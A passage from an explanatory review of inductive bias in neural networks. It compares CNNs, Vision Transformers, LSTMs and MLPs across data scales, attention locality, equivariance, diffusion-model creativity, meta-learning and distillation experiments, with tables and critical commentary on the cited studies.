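| 14 million | 85.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| about 300 million | 87.5% | 84.2% | 87.1% |

With 1.3 million pretraining images, the ResNet scored almost five points higher than ViT-L, and the larger ViT did worse than the smaller one. With 14 million or more, the ResNet's lead was less than half a point. ViT-L scored higher than the ResNet, reaching 87.8%, only after fine-tuning on larger images and averaging its weights over training steps. A still larger ViT reached 88.6%. The ViTs had a much clearer advantage in compute, since pretraining ViT-L took about a fifteenth of the ResNet's chip time. But the ResNet and the ViTs were trained with different optimizers, image sizes and numbers of passes through the data, so the differences in the table reflect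 whole training recipes as well as architectures.

A second experiment removed much of that problem. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ResNets and ViTs on random subsets of JFT with 9, 30 and 90 million images and on the full set, without retuning for the smaller subsets. A small ViT that ran slightly faster than ResNet-50 performed much worse than ResNet-50 with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more. The ranking of a larger ResNet and ViT reversed in the same way. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". This roughly fits the sample-complexity theorems for convolution, since needing fewer examples matters less when examples are plentiful.

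The hybrid networks, which put a ResNet in front of a ViT, followed the same pattern. One hybrid reached 84.9% on ImageNet with 106 exaFLOPs of pretraining (an exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations), while a plain ViT reached 84.2% with 224. At around 1,600 exaFLOPs, a hybrid and a plain ViT both scored 87.1%.

Network size may matter as well as the amount of data. Cazenavette and Lucey (2021), in *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases*, trained small networks to fill in hidden pixels of CIFAR-10 images, then tested how well the networks' internal features predicted the class. Convolution did best, followed by a design that mixes positions through fully connected layers, with attention far behind. They could not tell whether the small dataset or the small networks caused attention's poor result, and suspected both.

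### Better CNNs and equal budgets

The idea that ViTs make better use of large datasets came largely from comparisons with ResNets, which date from 2015. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, an updated CNN that matched or beat Swin Transformers of similar size, including after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. But Swin restricts attention to small windows, so both models have locality built in.

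Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, compared NFNets, a family of pure CNNs, with ViTs that have no such windows. They pretrained the NFNets on JFT-4B, which has about four billion labelled images, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The table lists their largest NFNet alongside published ViTs, with training time in core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips.

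| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Pretraining time |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (CNN) | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The amounts of compute are only roughly equal. Smith and colleagues estimated the ViTs' training times, and those networks had learned from an earlier version of the collection, with about three billion images. The comparison also depends on the chip, because NFNets suit the TPU-v4. On the older TPU-v3, the CNN would apparently have needed about 250,000 core hours, against 210,000 for ViT-g/14. So the table doesn't establish that CNNs need less compute, but it is good evidence that they keep benefiting from more data. The best NFNet trained on ImageNet alone had reached 86.8%. *CoAtNet* (2021), which combines convolution and attention layers, has the highest score of this group, 90.88% after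 pretraining on the three billion images.

*Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (Candogan, Afzal et al., 2026) describes ViTs as the dominant design for many vision tasks. In recent comparisons, CNNs match or outperform ViTs mainly when the task itself has few examples.

Kaya, Bilik and Stainvas (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation*, fine-tuned pretrained networks to estimate how far one image had been rotated and shifted to produce another. Two of the networks, a ViT and a CNN, allow an unusually fair comparison because each has about 87 million weights and both were pretrained on the same 400 million image-caption pairs. The ViT was more accurate when there was plenty of fine-tuning data, but the difference largely disappeared when there was little.

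The gap can be much larger in robot control. *X-Distill* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first trained small networks on ImageNet to reproduce the image features of DINOv2, a large pretrained ViT, then fine-tuned them to control simulated robots with ten demonstrations per task. Over 29 tasks, a ResNet-18 succeeded 90.7% of the time and a ViT of the same size (11 million weights) 57.2%. Part of this gap may come from the first stage, because ImageNet's 1.3 million images may also be too few for a ViT to learn to copy DINOv2 well. In another comparison, over 34 tasks, a small DINOv2 network scored 66.2% and a ResNet-18 with no pretraining scored 64.1%, so the CNN's built-in assumptions helped almost as much there as the ViT's large-scale pretraining.

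### Attention heads that become local

A ViT can learn to do what a convolution does. An attention head can always attend to the patch at a fixed offset, such as one to the left, and nine such heads with different offsets can together reproduce a 3×3 filter. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in trained ViTs, the position codes of nearby patches had become similar, as had those of patches in the same row or column, so the network had in effect learned the layout of the grid.

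They also measured how far across the image each head attends. If a_ij is the attention weight from patch i to patch j, the mean attention distance is the average over i of Σ_j a_ij · distance(i, j). In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image, while others attended mainly to nearby patches. These local heads were less common in hybrids, where a ResNet had already processed each neighbourhood, so local heads probably serve the same function as early convolutions.

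Whether such heads appear depends on the amount of data relative to the size of the network. Maithra Raghu and colleagues found in 2021 that large ViTs develop local heads in their early layers when trained on JFT but not when trained on ImageNet alone. A smaller ViT developed some on ImageNet. In the accuracy table above, large ViTs also do well when trained on JFT and badly when trained on ImageNet alone.

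The training method also affects how local a ViT's attention becomes. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) trained a ViT with 2.4 million weights on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They tried every combination of three common techniques. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. AutoAugment distorts shapes and colours, and label smoothing makes the target labels less certain. The table gives the lowest mean attention distance of any head, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal.

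| Training | Accuracy | Most local head |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 48.5% | 0.316 |
| CutMix only | 55.1% | 0.021 |
| AutoAugment only | 55.2% | 0.254 |
| Label smoothing only | 49.2% | 0.315 |
| AutoAugment and label smoothing | 55.6% | 0.210 |
| All three | 63.4% | 0.008 |

All four combinations with CutMix gave a value of 0.024 or less, and all four without it gave 0.210 or more. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix forces the network to recognize an object from part of the image, which makes local detail more useful.

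The most local head attends almost entirely to its own patch, so it combines neighbours far less than a convolution does. Each image is an 8×8 grid of patches with a diagonal about 9.9 patches long, so the head's distance of 0.008 of the diagonal is less than a tenth of a patch. A head that averaged evenly over a 3×3 neighbourhood would score about 0.11. CutMix and AutoAugment also raised accuracy by nearly the same amount when used alone, but only CutMix produced such local heads, so locality can't be the only route to better accuracy.

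The result comes from one random start per setting, and the effect was weaker on Tiny-ImageNet. With the full set of techniques, the lowest distance fell from 0.317 to 0.199 on CIFAR-10 but only from 0.301 to 0.244 on Tiny-ImageNet, where colour changes replaced AutoAugment.

### Equivariance after training

Locality is only one of the two assumptions in a convolution. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how closely hundreds of trained networks respect the other one. Their method shifts the image by a tiny amount t, applies the network, undoes the shift in the output, subtracts the original output and divides by t:

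error = lim_{t→0} (T_t⁻¹ f(T_t x) − f(x)) / t

A classifier's final scores have no shift to undo, so the error is the rate at which the scores change as the picture moves. An equivariant network has an error of zero. Gruver and colleagues averaged the squared error over images and found that trained ViTs were often more translation equivariant than trained CNNs. Across architectures, larger and more accurate networks tended to be more equivariant.

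The main cause of the errors is aliasing, which happens when a grid is too coarse to represent a fine pattern. For example, a wave with five cycles across eight sample points gives the same samples as a wave with three cycles running the other way. When the picture moves right, the samples therefore match a coarser wave moving left. In CNNs, discarding cells causes aliasing, as Zhang had shown, but so do the non-linear functions, because they distort smooth waves and so add finer ones. Aliasing also affects ViTs, where the largest source of error was the patch projection, which moves 16 pixels at a time.

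Despite these errors, a ViT can evidently learn much of its equivariance from data. However, Gruver and colleagues' measure covers only tiny shifts, so it does not test whether a network recognizes an object on the other side of the picture. Their result also seems to conflict with Michaeli and Soudry's report that ViTs are more sensitive to small shifts than standard CNNs. Different measures may explain some of the conflict, since a smooth change in a network's scores can still change its answer.

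### Putting locality back for small datasets

When there is too little data for a ViT to learn locality, some can be added by hand. *IBiT* (Giri, 2025) multiplies each head's attention weights by a learned mask that initially favours nearby patches. The full mask is a large table with one value for every pair of patches, but the favoured neighbourhood has the same shape around every patch. Shifting each row back by its row number therefore lines the rows up, and a few numbers per patch are enough to describe them.

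Giri's network with 6 million weights reached 74.2% when trained on ImageNet alone. The published figure for DeiT, a ViT with a training recipe designed for ImageNet-sized data, is 72.2%, and Giri's own DeiT run scored 71.5%. But much of the improvement seems to have come from differences in the training recipe. When Giri trained the masked network with CutMix, as DeiT does, it scored 72.2%, 0.7 points above the DeiT run.

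Giri concludes that CutMix interferes with learning locality, which is the opposite of what Santiago Toledo and Martínez found. The two results may be compatible, because a network that starts out local has less to gain from CutMix. Giri's experiment can't settle whether they are, because it includes no network that lacks both the masks and CutMix. The listed settings also suggest that the 74.2% run left out MixUp, which blends whole images.

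Candogan and colleagues' method, VIOLIN, uses a mask based on paths through the grid. Each path visits every patch once. If two patches are n steps apart along a path, its mask multiplies their attention score by γ^n, where γ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With a path that goes row by row through a 14×14 grid and γ = 0.9, the factor is 0.9 for the patch to the right but only 0.23 for the patch below, which is 14 steps away. A path that goes column by column reverses the two factors, so averaging the two masks gives both neighbours the same factor. VIOLIN averages over eight paths, including the Hilbert curve, which winds through one small block of the grid before moving on to the next.

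The mask is a weaker constraint than it may seem, because it acts on the scores before the softmax. It pulls the scores of distant patches towards zero, which lowers positive scores but raises negative ones. This limits how strongly the content of a distant patch can affect attention, but the network can still attend to that patch. Most of the learned values of γ also stayed close to 1.

Candogan and colleagues added the mask to pretrained ViTs and fine-tuned them on VTAB-1K, a set of 19 tasks with 1,000 training examples each. For DeiT-B, which has 86 million weights, average accuracy rose by about one percentage point on ordinary photographs and by 0.8 points on specialist images such as medical scans. It rose from 57.00% to 61.89% on the Structured tasks, which include counting objects and judging distances. They then compared other ways to add locality to the same network.

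| Addition to DeiT-B | Structured tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.00% |
| VIOLIN, eight paths | 61.89% |
| One curve and its transpose | 61.63% |
| A learned bias for each offset between patches, as in Swin | 61.58% |
| Convolutions inside the Transformer layers (LocalViT) | 61.50% |
| A mask based on row-plus-column distance | 58.37% |

The paper's own figures don't support its claim that the gain comes specifically from using several curves. One curve with its transpose gives about 95% of the improvement, and two quite different methods come within 0.4 points of the full method. The gain seems to depend on having some usable information about which patches are close together. It remains unclear why the row-plus-column mask, which uses arguably the most natural measure of distance on a grid, gives a weak result.

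The mask helped more when the network had less locality without it. Candogan and colleagues trained a small ViT on CIFAR-100 with one token per pixel, which removes even the locality that patches provide, and the mask raised accuracy from 60.8% to 68.0%. In ordinary training on ImageNet, it added 0.8 to 0.9 points for small supervised ViTs and less for larger ones.

### Where image diffusion models get their locality

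The question of built-in or learned locality also comes up for networks that generate images. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, using a network that has learned to recover clean images from noisy ones. In theory, perfect training should make it useless. Suppose the training images are x_1 to x_N and y is one of them with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each pixel. The denoiser with the lowest average squared error on the training images is

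D(y) = Σ_k w_k x_k, with w_k proportional to exp(−‖y − x_k‖² / 2σ²).

This is a weighted average of the training images. As σ shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the image closest to y, so the process ends in a copy of a training image, whereas real diffusion models produce new images.

Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), attribute the difference to two assumptions of a CNN, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the denoiser estimates each pixel from a small patch around it, so it compares patches instead of whole images. Equivariance means that the matching patch can come from anywhere in a training image. Different parts of the picture can then follow different training images, and the result is a mosaic of patches that agree with their neighbours.

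Suppose the training data contains only two rows of eight pixels, one all black and one all white. The ideal denoiser can only end at one of those two rows. A local denoiser that sees only a pixel and its immediate neighbours will, at the end of the process, make each pixel match the majority in its window. It therefore leaves unchanged any row in which every black or white stretch is at least two pixels long, such as three black, three white and two black pixels. There are 26 such rows, and 24 of them are not in the training data.

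The same mechanism accounts for some well-known errors, such as extra limbs. Late in the process, a local denoiser's output on one side of a body doesn't depend on how many arms are in the rest of the picture, so the figure can end up with too many even though each patch looks right.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by comparing the images it predicts with those that trained CNNs generated from the same noise. On several sets of small images, the median r² (the share of variation that the theory accounts for) was above 0.9. For a network that also had attention layers, it was about 0.77 on CIFAR-10.

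Artem Lukoianov, Chenyang Yuan and colleagues accept that the trained networks are local but dispute the reason. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025), they point to the best possible linear denoiser. For images with an average of zero and a table C of covariances between pixels, it is

D(y) = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹ y.

A fully connected layer could learn this formula, which does not assume locality. But suppose the correlation between pixels in a long row is 0.9 for neighbours, 0.9² for pixels two apart, and so on, and each pixel has variance 1. The weight that the denoiser gives to another pixel then shrinks with each step of distance, by a constant factor of about 0.04 when σ is 0.1, 0.63 when σ is 1 and 0.89 when σ is 10. The denoiser therefore relies mainly on close neighbours when there is little noise and averages over a wide area when there is a lot. If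 the statistics are the same everywhere in the row, the weights are too, so equivariance also comes from the data.

Lukoianov and colleagues found that trained networks have patterns of locality similar to those of the linear denoiser. On specialized datasets, the patterns were very different and followed the main ways in which those images vary. When they replaced Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with regions computed from pixel correlations, the formula matched a trained network's denoising more closely.

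The way Kamb and Ganguli set the patch size in their theory favours this account. They fit it to the trained network at each noise level instead of deriving it from the architecture, and it shrinks as the noise falls. The linear calculation predicts this change, but convolution alone cannot explain it, because the network's receptive field stays the same. The close match between theory and network is good evidence that local denoising produces new images, but weak evidence about where the locality comes from.

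The data can't be the whole explanation either. The same data also determine the denoiser that fits the training images best, which is the one that copies them. A network that behaves as if it had learned mainly the correlations between nearby pixels fits those images less well, so by definition it has an inductive bias. That bias might be a general preference for simple functions and have little to do with convolution. The drop in r² from above 0.9 to 0.77 suggests that attention layers change what a network generates, although the networks may have differed in other ways.

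Both explanations could also be partly right. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) notes that models deliberately restricted to local denoising have worked well in practice, and that real data often have a local structure. Building locality in would then work because the network would have learned much the same thing from the data. If convolution causes the extra limbs, replacing it with attention should remove most of them. But if the statistics of the images cause them, a Transformer trained on the same images would tend to make the same mistakes.

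## Direct comparisons: the same tasks given to each architecture

Giving several architectures the same tasks and examples makes it easier to settle disputes about where a network's bias comes from. These comparisons can also help people choose an architecture for a dataset, a choice that *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) describes as still largely trial and error.

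Bencomo and colleagues compared MLPs, CNNs, LSTMs and Transformers on three tasks: labelling the sixteen objects, computing remainders and recognizing handwritten characters. They presented the objects and numbers both as 32×32 images and as bitstrings, and the characters only as images. The CNNs received only images. The MLPs received each image as one flat list, while the LSTMs and Transformers received it as a sequence of 64 patches of 4×4 pixels. Each architecture started either from random weights or from weights adapted to tasks of the same kind. The researchers trained 430 separate models to produce the adapted weights.

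### Learning the starting weights

Meta-learning uses many related tasks to find starting weights from which a new task is easy to learn. MAML, a well-known method, learns only these weights. A network tuned this way differs from an ordinary one only in its starting weights, so, as *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, they must somehow contain the bias that makes it learn faster. Bencomo and colleagues cite a network that learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples when it started from meta-learned weights, while the same architecture needed about 20,000 when it started from ordinary ones.

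They used a related method that Li, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Meta-SGD* (2017). It learns the starting weights θ and also a list α with a separate step size for every weight. Each round of meta-training goes as follows:

1. Draw a few tasks (four, in this study), each with its own training and test examples.
2. For each task, take one step from the shared starting weights, θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L_train(θ), where L_train is the loss on that task's training examples.
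3. Measure the loss of θ′ on that task's test examples.
4. Add up the test losses, and change θ and α slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

When meta-training is over, the network learns a new task by taking a single step with the formula above.

A learner with two weights shows how this creates a bias. Suppose it computes θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and in every task the right answer is some multiple of x₁ and x₂ is irrelevant. A new task supplies one example, the input (1, 1) with the answer 6. The weights (6, 0), (0, 6) and (3, 3) all fit. Starting from (0, 0), the squared error has a gradient of −12 for both weights, so ordinary gradient descent moves them equally and ends at (3, 3). With learning rates α = (0.5, 0), one step gives (6, 0), which is the right rule. Meta-training favours this α because a non-zero α₂ would set the second weight to 12α₂, which gives a squared error of (12α₂)²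 on the test input (0, 1), where the answer should be 0. Lowering the test loss therefore pushes α₂ towards zero, and the learner comes to ignore x₂ without any change to its architecture.

In this example the bias is in the step sizes, not the initial weights. Li and colleagues tested Meta-SGD on fitting sine curves from 5, 10 or 20 points, and it had a lower error than MAML every time. Some of the effect that Bencomo and colleagues attribute to initial weights may therefore come from the learned step sizes.

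Meta-training for each architecture began with 16 combinations of depth and width. The combination that did best after 10,000 rounds continued training until it stopped improving. This procedure was repeated ten times. The networks that started from random weights used the same ten designs and trained for up to 200 steps of AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001. Because these designs were selected for their performance in meta-training, others might have done better from random weights.

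### Handwritten characters

Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Bencomo and colleagues used 30 alphabets for meta-training and 20 for testing. In each task, the network gets five drawings of each of 20 characters and has to classify new drawings of them, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Network | Random weights, 200 steps | Meta-learned, all 30 alphabets | Meta-learned, ancient alphabets only |
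|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| MLP | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

With only 100 labelled drawings and random weights, the CNN has a large lead, as the theorems on locality and weight sharing would suggest. The Transformer and the LSTM barely beat guessing. Both can read images as patches, since they did well in Lu and colleagues' experiments with far more data, but they needed more examples than this task supplies.

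Meta-learning raised the Transformer's accuracy by almost 78 points and brought it close to the CNN's, although the Transformer still made about twice as many errors. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that meta-learning considerably narrows the gap between architectures. That is true of the MLP and the Transformer, but the LSTM's gap to the CNN grew slightly, from 65 to 69 points.

The last column shows how much the learned bias depends on the characters used in meta-training. After meta-training only on ancient alphabets, the CNN kept 95% of its accuracy, the MLP 80%, the Transformer 62% and the LSTM 41%. The Transformer, which had gained the most from meta-learning, fell below the MLP. A CNN has locality and weight sharing whatever alphabets it trains on, while a Transformer has to learn its assumptions about images from the drawings.

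Having fewer alphabets can't explain these drops. There were 12 ancient alphabets and only five European ones, yet training on the European ones alone gave 94.8% for the CNN and 89.6% for the Transformer, practically the same as training on all 30. Ancient characters may differ more from those in the test, but the paper does not measure this.

Researchers can also build a bias into a model's starting weights. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) describes structured initialization, which sets a Vision Transformer's initial query and key weights so that its attention resembles small convolution filters. With this initialization, the model was more accurate on small and medium-sized datasets and remained competitive on large ones. However, training may not preserve the pattern, whereas a CNN's locality is fixed by its architecture.

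### Sixteen objects, as pictures and as bits

For the sixteen objects, a grammar generates logical rules such as "red and big", and the network must learn a new rule from 5, 10 or 15 labelled objects. The table gives average accuracy with 5 and with 15 labelled objects.

| Network and input | Random weights, 5 labels | Random weights, 15 labels | Meta-learned, 5 labels | Meta-learned, 15 labels |
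|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, image | 63.5% | 85.9% | 82.3% | 95.5% |
| CNN, image | 71.7% | 88.7% | 84.2% | 96.1% |
| LSTM, image | 71.5% | 87.1% | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Transformer, image | 71.6% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 96.4% |
| MLP, bits | 67.1% | 86.2% | 82.9% | 96.5% |
| LSTM, bits | 73.4% | 90.8% | 85.6% | 96.3% |
| Transformer, bits | 70.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% | 95.5% |

With five labels, the gap between the best and worst rows shrinks from 9.9 points with random weights to 3.5 with meta-learned ones. With 15 labels, it shrinks from 4.9 points to 1.0. The five-label results are better evidence, because a learner given 15 labels has little left to infer. If the test covers all sixteen objects, a learner that memorized the labels of 15 different objects and guessed the last would score 96.9%.

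This setting is the most favourable for meta-learning because the test rules come from the same grammar as the training rules. The evidence here supports Bencomo and colleagues' view that quite different architectures can acquire the same bias.

Their explanation of the differences between networks with random weights is less convincing. They argue that bitstrings require an understanding of positional order, which LSTMs and Transformers encode naturally and MLPs lack. But an MLP has a separate weight for each bit, so it can treat colour and size differently from the first step. The LSTM and the Transformer reuse the same weights at every position, so they need the reading order or a position code to identify which feature a bit stands for. The order of the features is also arbitrary, since listing size before colour would not make "red and big" any easier or harder to state.

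On bits, the LSTM beat the MLP by about five to six points at every label count. The Transformer led the MLP by three points with five labels and by half a point with 10. With 15 labels, the Transformer scored 86.4% and the MLP 86.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. If encoding order were the advantage, both sequence models should have clearly beaten the MLP. The results therefore show an advantage for the LSTM, but only a weak one for sequence models in general. The LSTM's advantage might come from its gates or from how well the shared step size suited it, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

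### Remainders, with a yardstick

In the third task, a network learns to predict the remainder when a whole number from 0 to 99 is divided by a modulus m. It trains on 20, 40 or 100 examples with a little noise added to the answers, and the score is the mean squared error.

These scores can be compared with the error from always guessing the same number. If the remainders 0 to m − 1 are equally common, the best constant guess is their average, (m − 1)/2, and its mean squared error is their variance, (m² − 1)/12. For m = 10, the guess is 4.5 and the error is 8.25. With the best constant for each modulus, the error averages about 44 over the odd moduli up to 39 and about 48 over the even moduli up to 40. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so even a perfect rule would have a mean squared error of 0.01.

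In one version of the task, Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on odd moduli and tested on both odd and even ones. These are the errors with 40 examples:

| Network and input | Odd moduli, used in meta-training | Even moduli, new |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, bits | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, image | 0.12 | 1.05 |
| MLP, image | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| MLP, bits | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| CNN, image | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| Transformer, image | 0.53 | 1.73 |
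| Transformer, bits | 0.89 | 1.35 |
| Best constant guess | about 44 | about 48 |

All the networks did far better than the constant guess, including on even moduli, each of which is close to an odd modulus from meta-training. A mean squared error near 1 could mean that most answers are off by about one, or that a few are badly wrong. With m = 20, answering 0 instead of 19 for one number in a hundred adds 3.6 to the error.

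These results also count against the explanation based on order. On the same bitstrings, the Transformer did worse than the MLP. The LSTM did best on bits, which would make sense if it used the step-by-step remainder rule, but it also had the lowest error on images for the odd moduli.

The sets of 100 examples include every number from 0 to 99, so a lookup table would have an error of only about 0.02. The meta-trained networks still had errors of 0.97 to 2.06 on even moduli. They had no new numbers to generalize to, so one step must not have been enough to fit the examples.

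In the harder version, Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on moduli from 1 to 20 and tested on moduli from 21 to 40. Every architecture did far worse on the new moduli, a drop they call catastrophic and attribute to the distance between the test moduli and those in meta-training. That distance surely contributes, but the limit of one step may matter too. They did not report whether meta-trained networks would recover with more steps.

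The scores for random weights are hard to interpret. After one step of AdamW, the error on bits was 7 to 12.3 for the LSTM, 12 to 16 for the Transformer, and 32 to 42 for the MLPs and CNNs. All of these beat the constant guess. But the first step of AdamW changes each weight by only about 0.001, and a network with ordinary random weights starts with answers close to zero. Answering zero every time would give an error of about 180 on the even moduli, far above the reported scores. Different scaling of the answers or a different set of test moduli might account for the low scores, but the paper doesn't explain them. It uses them to argue that LSTMs suit the task even without meta-learning, and that argument is weak until somebody explains the scores.

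Bencomo and colleagues conclude that a network's architecture constrains it only weakly compared with its initial weights, except when the network has to generalize far beyond its meta-training tasks. Teney and colleagues say their results challenge the idea that one architecture could be optimal for a vast set of tasks. The two conclusions are compatible because meta-learned weights can make up for a poorly matched architecture when many closely related tasks are available, whereas Teney and colleagues trained their networks from scratch.

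### What a network does with one example

All of Bencomo and colleagues' tasks have a right answer, so their scores reflect both a network's preferences and its ability to learn. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, separated the two by using training sets so small that several simple rules fit. They trained sequence-to-sequence LSTMs (with and without attention), CNNs and Transformers from 100 random starts each, and counted how many networks followed a given rule on every test input.

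In one task, the only training example paired an input of 40 *a*'s with an output of 40 *b*'s. A network could learn either to write one *b* for each *a* or always to write 40 *b*'s. When tested on inputs of 30 to 50 *a*'s, all of the LSTMs without attention and 99% of those with attention wrote one *b* for each *a*. More than 90% of the CNNs and 97% of the Transformers always wrote 40 *b*'s.

In a similar task, the example paired 20 *a*'s with 40 *b*'s. Three rules fit this example: doubling the number of *a*'s, adding 20 to it, or memorizing the output and always writing 40 *b*'s. With this example, 98% of the LSTMs with attention doubled. When the example was 10 *a*'s and 20 *b*'s, 95% of the LSTMs without attention added 10. The CNNs and Transformers memorized the output at every example length.

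Counting is easy for an LSTM because its cell can change by the same amount at every symbol. A Transformer that averages over a row of identical symbols gets the same result for 30 symbols as for 40, so it can detect the length only through its position codes. A convolution also produces the same output everywhere inside such a row. This fits the main result, but it doesn't explain why the LSTMs' preferences depended on the length of the example, or why none of them counted when it had 10 *a*'s and 10 *b*'s.

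Counting perfect runs misses weaker preferences, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured description length. They trained a network on the ambiguous examples, then revealed the answers that one candidate rule gives to the test inputs, one at a time or in small blocks. Before each answer, they recorded how improbable the network considered it, and afterwards they retrained the network with that answer included. The total is

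L = −Σ_t log p_{t−1}(y_t | x_t),

where p_{t−1} is the probability from the network trained on everything revealed so far. An answer with probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the total, and one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69. The rule with the lower total comes more easily to the network. For example, none of the LSTMs without attention followed either rule perfectly after seeing 10 *a*'s, but the total was 49 for memorizing and 88 for counting.

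Their third task used four strings of nine symbols, such as *aaaabaaaa*, where the answer is both the fifth symbol and the middle one. All the CNNs learned to output the fifth symbol, and 69% of the Transformers learned to output the middle one. Among the LSTMs, 30% of those with attention and 5% of those without consistently chose the middle symbol, and none chose the fifth. Kharitonov and Chaabouni interpreted a preference for the middle as a hierarchical bias, meaning that the network treats the string as pairs of matching symbols nested around a centre, a kind of nesting that many rules of grammar depend on.

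The CNNs' preference probably comes from their learned code for each position rather than from convolution, which treats every position alike. A separate trainable code for the fifth slot makes it easy to learn "output the fifth symbol". The Transformers instead encoded position with fixed sines and cosines. Dropout, which randomly switched off half of a network's units during training, also affected the results. With much lower dropout, the networks shifted towards the fifth symbol.

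### A third rule that fits

In *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Wilson and Frank (2023) noticed that another rule, outputting the least frequent symbol, fits the same four strings. Kharitonov and Chaabouni had always put the odd symbol in the middle of their test strings, so the middle symbol was also the rarest. If the odd symbol is moved elsewhere, the two rules give different outputs.

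| Input | Middle symbol | Fifth symbol | Rarest symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aaaabaaaa* (training) | b | b | b |
| *aabaa* (earlier test) | b | a | b |
| *abaaa* (new test) | a | a | b |

On the new test strings, 79% of the Transformers output the rarest symbol every time, and none consistently chose the middle one. Their apparent hierarchical bias was a bias toward counting. This fits how attention works, since averaging over a string shows which symbol is more common, as in the majority task. The CNNs still favored the fifth symbol in 84% of runs. No LSTM followed any of the three rules consistently, but when the middle and fifth symbols differed, LSTMs chose the middle one more often.

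Wilson and Frank then tried to teach the hierarchical rule with richer data. They used 40 strings of varying length, built outwards from the centre, in which the middle symbol was still the rarest whenever the symbols differed. All 100 Transformers used the counting rule instead. When shorter strings were more common, as they are when a grammar nests phrases at random, 95% used it. Marking the nesting with brackets, so that *babab* became *[b[a[b]a]b]*, lowered these figures to 70% and 18% respectively, but no Transformer switched consistently to the middle symbol.

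With brackets, 74% of the CNNs trained on the first dataset and 55% of those trained on the second chose the middle symbol. But the middle symbol is also the only one with an opening bracket just before it and a closing bracket just after. A filter three symbols wide can detect that pattern without representing any nesting, so this result fits a CNN's bias toward local patterns.

A similar problem affected Kharitonov and Chaabouni's fourth task. They trained networks to copy each of 40 symbols, and to write some of them three times when the word "thrice" came first. They then tested whether the networks would triple the remaining symbols. With 6, 24 and 36 tripled symbols in training, 0%, 13% and 75% of CNNs tripled every remaining one. But the number of remaining symbols fell from 34 to 16 to 4, which made a perfect score easier. A network with a 90% chance of tripling each new symbol correctly,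 independently of the others, would get a perfect score 3%, 19% and 66% of the time.

When Wilson and Frank kept the test the same size, only 3 of 300 CNNs followed any one pattern throughout, and one in a hundred of those trained on 24 tripled symbols always tripled correctly. Tripling still became the CNNs' most common response as the number of examples grew, so the trend was real, but the count of perfect runs had exaggerated it. LSTMs often wrote three symbols but got only the first right. They had apparently learned that "thrice" calls for three symbols, but not which ones.

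The training data can matter more than the architecture. Wilson and Frank also used SCAN, a set of simple English-like commands that networks translate into sequences of actions. When the training set contained "jump" only by itself, only the CNNs could use it in longer commands, and they did so poorly. When "jump" also appeared in other combinations, but never with "twice" or "thrice", all the architectures handled most commands that combined "jump" with those words. They did worse on "jump twice" than on longer commands such as "jump opposite right twice". Wilson and Frank suggest this is because the word pair "jump twice" never occurs in training.

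Two architectures given the same task may not receive the same information. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) compares an LSTM and a Transformer that learn new commands from a few worked examples. By default, the part of the LSTM that processes the question gets only the question, while the Transformer gets the question and all the worked examples. The study retrained both in one framework and gave the LSTM the examples too, so that the comparison would reflect the architectures more than the training procedures.

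### Passing a bias from teacher to student

A network can also acquire a bias from another network. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to match a trained teacher network's outputs or internal features as well as the correct labels. The two can have different architectures, so a CNN might teach an MLP or a Vision Transformer, or an LSTM might teach a Transformer. Distillation doesn't change the student's architecture, and the student doesn't need the teacher after training.

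Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, investigated what a CNN has to pass on for this to work. Their teacher was a 56-layer ResNet that had trained only on the same images as the student, so it brought no outside data. The student was a small ViT. During training, an extra module arranged the student's features on the same grid as the teacher's and penalized the differences at each position. On CIFAR-100, where the teacher scored 70.4%, the results were:

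| How the ViT trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 65.1% |
| Labels and the CNN's outputs | 69.1% |
| Labels and the CNN's features, each in its place | 82.4% |
| The same, with the places shuffled | 68.4% |

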